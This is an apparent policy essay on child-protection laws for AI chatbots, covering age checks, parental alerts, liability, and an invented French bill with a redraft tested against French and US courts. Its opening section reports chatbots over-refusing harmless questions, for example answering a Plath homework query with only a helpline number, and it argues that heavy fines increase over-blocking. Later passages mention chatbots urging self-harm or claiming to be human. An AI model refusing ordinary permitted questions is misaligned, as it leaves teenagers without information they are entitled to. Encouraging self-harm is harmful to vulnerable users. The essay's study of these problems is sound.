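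Newer models refuse fewer ordinary requests. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model refused fewer than one in 100 harmless prompts. But that average is weak evidence of how often the model refuses the questions most at risk from a child-protection law. If teenagers ask a chatbot 100,000 legitimate questions a day about drugs, sex or self-harm, a refusal rate of 6 percent leaves 6,000 unanswered, and a rate of 1 percent leaves 1,000.

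Pressure to refuse dangerous requests more often can also lead models to refuse harmless ones more often. In *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui, Chiang and colleagues tested models on a much larger set of prompts and found that those that rejected more toxic requests tended to reject more harmless ones too. This is a correlation across models, and better training can weaken it, but it supports the concern that heavy fines for bad replies would increase over-blocking.

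Refusal tests also miss some of the useful answers teenagers lose. A chatbot that responds to a homework question about Sylvia Plath's death with only a helpline number has not technically refused. A challenger would therefore want to test a chatbot before and after a law took effect, using questions teenagers actually ask, and have people judge whether the answers were useful.

### Should a chatbot alert a child's parents?

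An alert to a parent could save a child's life, because a parent can remove pills, stay in the room and call a doctor, none of which a chatbot can do. Most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell no trusted adult, so an alert may be the only warning their parents get. European states must also protect children's lives and safety, and American constitutional law gives parents a right to direct their children's upbringing.

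But the alert discloses something the child chose not to tell the parent. It may reveal that the child is gay, is pregnant or has been writing about violence at home, and in the last case it could reach the person responsible for the violence. Even accurate alerts may lead teenagers who expect them to stop confiding in the chatbot or move to a service that never alerts anyone. No study has yet measured how many would do so.

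False alarms add to the loss of privacy. Suppose 5,000 of a chatbot's 1 million teenage users are in immediate danger in a given month. A detector that flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of the rest would send 4,500 correct alerts and 9,950 false ones. More than two-thirds of the alerted parents would be wrongly told that their child was in danger. Human review, which OpenAI has used for its parental notifications since 2025, could remove many of these errors, but it also means that a stranger reads the child's conversation.

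European judges would weigh the child's right to private life against the danger, and would probably accept an alert when a child's life is at immediate risk. A duty to report every mention of sadness, drugs or sex would be hard to justify, particularly for a 17-year-old. The contents of the alert also matter, because a parent can act on a warning that a child may be in danger without seeing the transcript. California allows either an alert or a crisis line, which leaves a way to protect a child whose parent is the danger.

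In the United States, a company could object that a mandatory alert forces it to speak to parents, and a teenager could object that the alert deters them from asking for information. Neither argument has a close precedent. An alert about imminent suicide would have a better chance of surviving strict scrutiny than Colorado's warnings, because the state cannot deliver the alert itself without knowing which child is in danger.

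### Is liability after harm a milder alternative?

A legislature could drop most of these duties and let families sue when a chatbot injures a child. Officials would not have to list forbidden subjects in advance. The law would leave the many harmless conversations alone and let each company decide how to make its product safer. A court could also consider the whole exchange and what the company knew. Brooks's ruling gives this argument some support, because he treated enforcing an existing criminal law as a less restrictive alternative to new duties on platforms.

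But the threat of damages can deter speech as much as rules do. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court recognised that fear of large damages may inhibit speech more than fear of prosecution. A jury that decides after a death whether a company "should have known" applies much the same standard that Brooks found too vague. A provider that cannot predict the verdict may stop its chatbot from discussing whole subjects. A clear rule against chatbots telling children to kill themselves could restrict less speech than years of unpredictable lawsuits.

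Liability also comes too late to protect the child in the case. Some families will lack the money or the chat logs to sue, and a company may go bankrupt before it pays. Lawsuits can also restrict future conduct. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, and such an order would be a ban that no legislature had debated. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the suit to also give lawmakers ideas for new statutes.

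Companies also weaken the argument when they invoke the First Amendment against injury claims, as Character.AI did in *Garcia*. If courts accepted that defence, a state could reasonably answer that lawsuits would rarely succeed and so are no alternative to a rule against encouraging self-harm.

Europe will soon test a version of liability after harm. A new EU directive makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, that they place on the market after 9 December 2026, and covers medically recognised psychological damage. It does not treat information itself as a product. The EU Court took the same view under the older rules in 2021, in a case about a reader who had followed a newspaper's tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A family suing over a chatbot will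 therefore have to show a fault in the software, not only in the words it produced.

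## How would a chatbot bill be drafted to survive review?

A legislature can correct many of the faults that courts found in earlier laws without giving up its aim. The bill below and its redraft are invented. In this example, a French deputy tables the bill in 2027.

> **Bill to protect minors from conversational AI (invented)** (a) No person under 15 may use any conversational AI service. (b) Providers must verify their users' ages. (c) Providers must prevent all harmful output. A provider that fails must pay 4 percent of its annual worldwide turnover. (d) The regulator may block a service that breaches this law, without applying to a judge.

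### The four clauses in court

Clause (a) would fail under the Constitutional Council's August 2026 decision on the social media ban. That ban at least exempted encyclopedias and educational directories, whereas clause (a) exempts nothing, so a 14-year-old could not ask a railway company's chatbot for a train time. Clause (a) also gives parents no say.

More evidence of harm in general would not save the clause. The French government told the Council that the health agency Anses had reviewed over a thousand studies on social networks. It also cited a simulation in which excessive use in adolescence caused almost 600,000 extra depressive episodes over the lifetimes of people born between 1990 and 2012. The Council still rejected the ban because it covered services with no established risks, and the evidence on chatbots is thinner.

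Clause (b) at least mentions age checks, which the social media law did not. But the Council wanted parliament to set the conditions and limits for proof of age, and clause (b) sets none, so a company could comply by photographing every user's passport and keeping the pictures.

The French government argued that only EU law could regulate how platforms check ages. Cirhigiri and Witting (2026), in *France’s Constitutional Council Ruling Tests the Limits of Social Media Bans*, answer that the relevant safeguards appear only in the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, so a French statute could have included them. They also warn that safeguards alone might not make widespread age checks constitutional. Clause (b) is especially open to this objection because it makes adults prove their age to use any chatbot, whatever it does.

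The Avia ruling is the main threat to clause (c). The Avia law listed the offences that platforms had to recognise, but clause (c) refers only to "harmful" output. Advice about fasting may harm a child with an eating disorder but help one preparing for Ramadan. The clause also gives a careful provider no defence. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the penalty would be 400 million. If answering a sensitive question had a one-in-100-million chance of leading to that penalty, each answer would cost the company four euros on average, so it would probably refuse to answer.

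The wording and the fixed penalty are further weaknesses. The Miller bill on social networks originally included an offence for parents who allowed "excessive" or "unsuitable" use of digital tools, and the Conseil d'Etat objected that these terms were too imprecise for criminal law. French courts also expect heavy administrative penalties to have clear definitions, and whoever imposes a penalty to be able to adjust it to the case. Because a provider controls its own chatbot, a bill could justifiably require more care from it than from a platform, but could not require perfection.

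HADOPI is a weaker precedent against clause (d) than it appears, because the clause would block one service rather than the whole internet. The Council has since accepted blocks on pornography sites, but with time to comply and a yearly review, both of which are missing from clause (d). Blocking a general-purpose chatbot would also deprive millions of adults of lawful information, making the case more like HADOPI. French law would allow the provider to challenge the block in an administrative court even if the statute did not mention it, but the block would normally stay in place during the challenge.

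### The redraft

The new version restricts particular functions instead of whole chatbots.

> **Article 1. Companion functions**
>
> 1. A companion function simulates a friendship, romance or family relationship with the user and retains personal details between conversations.
> 2. The minister may by decree list a service whose companion function poses a serious risk to the health or safety of minors. The decree must cite published evidence about that service, including tests of its replies and existing safeguards.
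> 3. Before listing a service, the minister must publish the regulator's opinion and give the provider 30 days to respond. The minister must remove the service from the list once the provider has corrected the risk.
> 4. A listing also covers any service that substantially reproduces the listed one.
>
> **Article 2. Ages and parents**
>
> 1. A child under 13 may use a listed companion function only with a parent's authorisation, which expires after six months.
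> 2. A child aged 13 or 14 also needs a parent's authorisation, which lasts until a parent withdraws it.
> 3. A minor aged 15 to 17 needs no authorisation, but the provider may not send unrequested messages encouraging the minor to return to the conversation.
> 4. Before the parent decides, the provider must supply a plain summary of the known risks and safeguards. The parent may authorise only certain uses or set a daily limit.
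> 5. An authorisation gives the parent no access to the child's conversations. A guardian, or the public service that cares for the child, may act in the parent's place.
>
> **Article 3. Proof of age**
>
> 1. A provider must obtain proof of age before it opens a listed companion function, or sexually explicit role-play, to any user. This law requires no proof of age for other uses.
> 2. The proof may disclose only the user's age bracket. An independent checker must issue it without learning which service the user wants to visit.
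> 3. A parent must prove parental responsibility to the checker, not to the provider.
> 4. The checker must delete all documents and images once it has decided. Nobody may use these data for another purpose.
> 5. The checker must offer a method for people without a smartphone, and a human reviewer must decide appeals.
> 6. The data-protection authority must inspect checkers every year and publish its findings.
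>
> **Article 4. Defined harms**
>
> 1. Every provider of conversational AI must take reasonable steps to prevent its service from:
>    - urging a user towards suicide or self-harm, or giving a method to a user who has expressed that intention;
>    - engaging in sexually explicit role-play with a minor;
>    - claiming to be human, or a licensed health professional, when a user sincerely asks.
> 2. This article does not restrict factual information or support on mental health, sexuality, contraception or drugs.
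> 3. In judging whether steps were reasonable, the court must consider the provider's testing, its response to known failures, and how often its service refuses lawful questions. A single prohibited reply does not prove a breach.
>
> **Article 5. Enforcement**
>
> 1. The regulator must give a provider 15 days to answer its findings and another 15 to comply.
> 2. If a serious breach continues, the regulator may ask the Paris judicial court to impose a penalty of up to 4 percent of turnover or to block the function concerned. The court may block a whole service only if no narrower order would work.
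> 3. If a life is in immediate danger, the regulator may suspend a function itself. The suspension ends after 72 hours unless the court confirms it.
> 4. The regulator may apply this law to a provider based in another EU member state only by an individual decision, after following the procedure EU law requires.
> 5. Compliance with this law is no defence to a claim for damages.
>
> **Article 6. Review**
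>
> 1. Providers must give accredited researchers the aggregated data they need to study this law's effects.
> 2. An independent panel must report to parliament by 30 June 2029 on harms, benefits, wrongful refusals and errors in age checks.
> 3. Articles 1 to 3 expire on 31 December 2029 unless parliament renews them.

The words "health or safety" in Article 1 are deliberately narrow. A text in the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du lundi 26 janvier 2026* (2026) would have allowed the government to list social networks likely to harm a child's "physical, mental or moral" development. A minister could use the word "moral" against a chatbot that talks frankly about same-sex relationships, and the European Court of Human Rights has rejected that kind of aim. Article 1 also keeps homework help available when a general-purpose chatbot's companion function is listed.

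The Council may not require the parental exception in Article 2, since it did not say in its decision whether a ban limited to dangerous services would need one. A legislature that wanted an absolute ban on the worst companion chatbots could put it in a separate article, which the Council could strike down while leaving the rest in force. Article 4 likewise does not depend on the list in Article 1, to avoid a repeat of the Avia law, which fell almost entirely.

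Article 4 covers every chatbot, not just companions, because of cases like Adam Raine's. Its rules on suicide and on chatbots claiming to be human protect all users, so they require no age check. Article 5 restores the role for judges in the first Miller bill, which, according to the Conseil d'Etat, would have let the president of the Paris judicial court order a network to install age checks.

A final bill would also need transitional rules. The Conseil d'Etat noted that closing children's social media accounts could not remove their rights in what they had created. A child who has written a long story with a chatbot character should therefore be able to download it before the provider closes the function.

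The definition of a companion function would still cause disputes. The French government defended its social media law partly by arguing that companies already knew whether they met the EU definitions it borrowed. Companies would not have that certainty with a new definition, and one might argue that its affectionate assistant simulates good service rather than friendship. The European Commission could also object that the AI Act already covers part of the subject.

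### The same redraft in an American court

If an American state copied these articles, substituting its own regulator and courts, several provisions that help in France would do little, and one would make the law harder to defend.

| Provision | In France | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Definition based on a simulated relationship | Helps: targets a particular danger | Hurts: probably leads to strict scrutiny |
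| List based on evidence about each service | Helps: establishes the risk | Helps only if the evidence is strong enough, probably including causation |
| Parental authorisation | Helps, and may be essential | Uncertain |
| Different rules by age | Helps: takes account of maturity | Helps a little: reduces the burden on older teenagers |
| Privacy conditions | Essential | Reduce the burden on adults, but cannot save an invalid restriction |
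| Exception for factual information | Helps: reduces over-blocking | Narrows Article 4, which is content-based anyway |
| Court order before blocking | Helps | May not help, because a judge's order can also be an unlawful restraint |
| Review and expiry date | Helps: limits the restriction in time | Little help: the state needs its evidence from the start |

The American and French requirements conflict mainly over how a bill defines the chatbots it covers. A Florida-style definition based on features and heavy use might receive intermediate scrutiny in the United States, but it would not show the French Council that a particular chatbot is dangerous. A drafter would have to write a different Article 1 for each country.

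Parental authorisation is hard to assess because American judges disagree about it. In the Sixth Circuit's Ohio case, Judge Clay upheld a consent rule under strict scrutiny but wrote that parental consent "will not always be narrowly tailored". A state relying on his opinion would need evidence that a parent's involvement makes companion chatbots safer.

Calvert objects that Clay accepted a "potentially significant connection" between social media and harm, although the Supreme Court had required a direct causal link in the video game case. If Calvert is right, the published tests of chatbots' replies would not be enough to justify Article 2. The question may reach the Supreme Court. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reported in October that NetChoice had previewed a petition against the Ohio law.

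Challengers could also propose a milder alternative to Article 3. Ambrose recommends an optional "child flag", a device setting that parents can switch on to tell apps and websites that the user is a child. Adults would not have to prove their age. The state would have to show why this was not enough, perhaps because many parents would never find the setting. In July 2026, the Supreme Court declined to stop Texas from enforcing its law on age checks and parental consent for app downloads, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). The decision helps states in practice, but it does not establish that the law is constitutional.

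A French lawyer might not expect Article 5 to face a constitutional problem in the United States. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let a judge close a newspaper for publishing scandalous and defamatory material. The law was unconstitutional even though a judge issued the order, because the order restrained future publication. If courts treated a chatbot's replies as protected speech, an order blocking the whole chatbot over past replies could fail for the same reason. An American version should rely mainly on penalties, or on orders against narrowly defined unlawful output.

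### What the redraft costs in protection

The redraft protects some children less than the original bill would have if courts had upheld it. A companion chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations falls outside Article 1, even if it tells a 12-year-old every evening that it loves them. A service must lock any listed function, but one that nobody has tested stays open. Under Article 4, a provider that took reasonable care owes no penalty for a single terrible reply.

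Listing also takes time. Suppose a new companion chatbot launches on 1 January. If the regulator tests it for three months, the provider takes its 30 days to respond and the minister needs another month, children can use the companion function without a parent's permission until about June. For a company based in Ireland, the EU procedure in Article 5 could add more time and would also delay Article 4's duties.

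Parents are the least predictable part of the scheme. Some will agree or refuse without reading the summary. Clay acknowledged that some children cannot obtain consent and that others may give up because of the effort. Cirhigiri and Witting point to children in foster care and children whose parents are absent or disengaged. They add that common ways of verifying a parent exclude people without bank accounts or identity papers, and that separated parents may disagree.

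The redraft lets a guardian or care service act, but this does not help a child whose abusive parent is present. Asking that parent for permission could reveal that the child wants someone to confide in. Keeping general-purpose chatbots open reduces this harm, because the child can still ask them where to get help. Article 2 also lets either parent withdraw an authorisation for a 13- or 14-year-old, so a quarrel between separated parents could end the child's access. If both parents had to agree to withdraw it, a careless parent could overrule a worried one.

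In France, these drawbacks are easier to accept because a struck-down law protects nobody. If a replacement for the social media ban arrives in spring 2027, the original's broad wording will have caused a delay of about six months. A narrower law passed in July might have protected some children during that time.

Legislatures might calculate differently where courts review a law only after it takes effect. A broad ban could then operate for years before a court strikes it down. It might protect more children during that time, but it would also restrict people's rights.

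### Could companies weaken the law through exemptions?

Companies can seek exemptions through the same definitions, lists and defences that help a law survive review. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that some state laws enacted in 2026 with heavy input from the technology industry exempt most of the popular chatbots. One objection is therefore that advice to draft narrowly helps companies get the exemptions they lobby for.

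Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a similar Oregon law. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could benefit Meta and Google. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor before certain duties applied, so a company could benefit from not finding out whether a user was a minor. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona but did not answer Transformer's questions about its role in writing them.

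The redraft has similar weaknesses. A company could shorten its chatbot's memory to avoid Article 1, contest every listing in court, or persuade a minister that its safeguards are adequate. "Reasonable steps" could come to mean whatever the largest companies already do.

To be constitutional, an exemption should depend on the risk to children. An arithmetic tutor with no companion function does not pose the danger that Article 1 addresses, so exempting it protects children's access to information. A companion inside a messaging app can cause the same harm as one in its own app, and the French decision does not require parliament to exempt it. The redraft therefore treats embedded and stand-alone chatbots alike.

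The exemption for companies that do not know a user's age is harder to reject. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, argued that Hawaii's bill could still push companies to check ages or collect excessive data. The French Council raised a related privacy concern. Article 3 locks the restricted functions for all users until they prove their age, so a company cannot avoid the restrictions by not knowing how old a user is. The rest of the chatbot stays open without an age check.

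Companies could still influence the list, because they know more about their products than the regulator does. Published reasons, researchers' access to data and the expiry date would make a bad exemption easier to find and remove. If the regulator failed to act, claims for damages would provide some protection, but only after an injury. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged chatbot harms, and Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reported that such cases could set standards before Congress does.

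A duty that survives review may still achieve little. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* supports federal rules that would require statements that chatbots are not sentient, ban gamified rewards, and require a pause and referral when users ask about self-harm. These measures are reasonable, and most would be easier to defend than an age limit. But they would allow a companion chatbot to build an exclusive relationship with a child unless Google's proposed "interaction guidelines" also covered that behaviour.

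### Lessons for other AI safety laws

Several drafting choices would also help laws on other dangers, such as a law requiring tests of whether advanced AI models can help someone build a weapon. Parliament should define which models the law covers, put the main safeguards in the statute and require reasonable steps instead of perfect results. It could also let a regulator suspend a dangerous service quickly, provided a judge reviews the order within days. Quick suspension matters even more in an emergency of this kind than under the chatbot bill, because a court may not be able to repair the damage afterwards.

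The rulings on compulsory warnings also matter for drafting. In its New York case, NetChoice objects that social media companies must "speak the state's preferred message", as Law360 reported. A duty to give a regulator test results or reports of serious accidents would be easier to defend, because it concerns facts about the company's own product that the state may be unable to get elsewhere. A duty to tell users that AI threatens humanity would be much more like the warnings companies are now challenging.

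A bill could also still contain convenient exemptions. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google's plan reserves a new regulator for the most advanced models and treats other harms as familiar problems for existing law. That division may be sensible for some risks, but legislators should test it against the actual danger, as they would an exemption for embedded chatbots.

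The rules on parents and graded ages do not carry over to rules for adults, and the extra freedom that courts give states to keep some material from minors does not either. A law that stopped adults from getting lawful but disturbing answers would need a stronger justification than Article 4's ban on sexual role-play with children does. But many safety duties do not restrict what anyone reads or writes. A company challenging a duty to protect its model from theft would probably have to rely more on its business freedom or property rights than on free expression.

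The requirement of established risk applies only partly to dangers such as an AI-assisted epidemic. Researchers can study the effects of companion chatbots because many children already use them, but a government cannot wait for an epidemic before regulating the models that might make one possible. For such dangers, a statute should let tests of a model's capabilities count as evidence before anyone has been harmed. A court weighing benefits against burdens could accept a small probability of a very large loss as grounds for regulation, especially if the law only required testing and securing the model. Banning the model from public use would be harder to justify on the same evidence.
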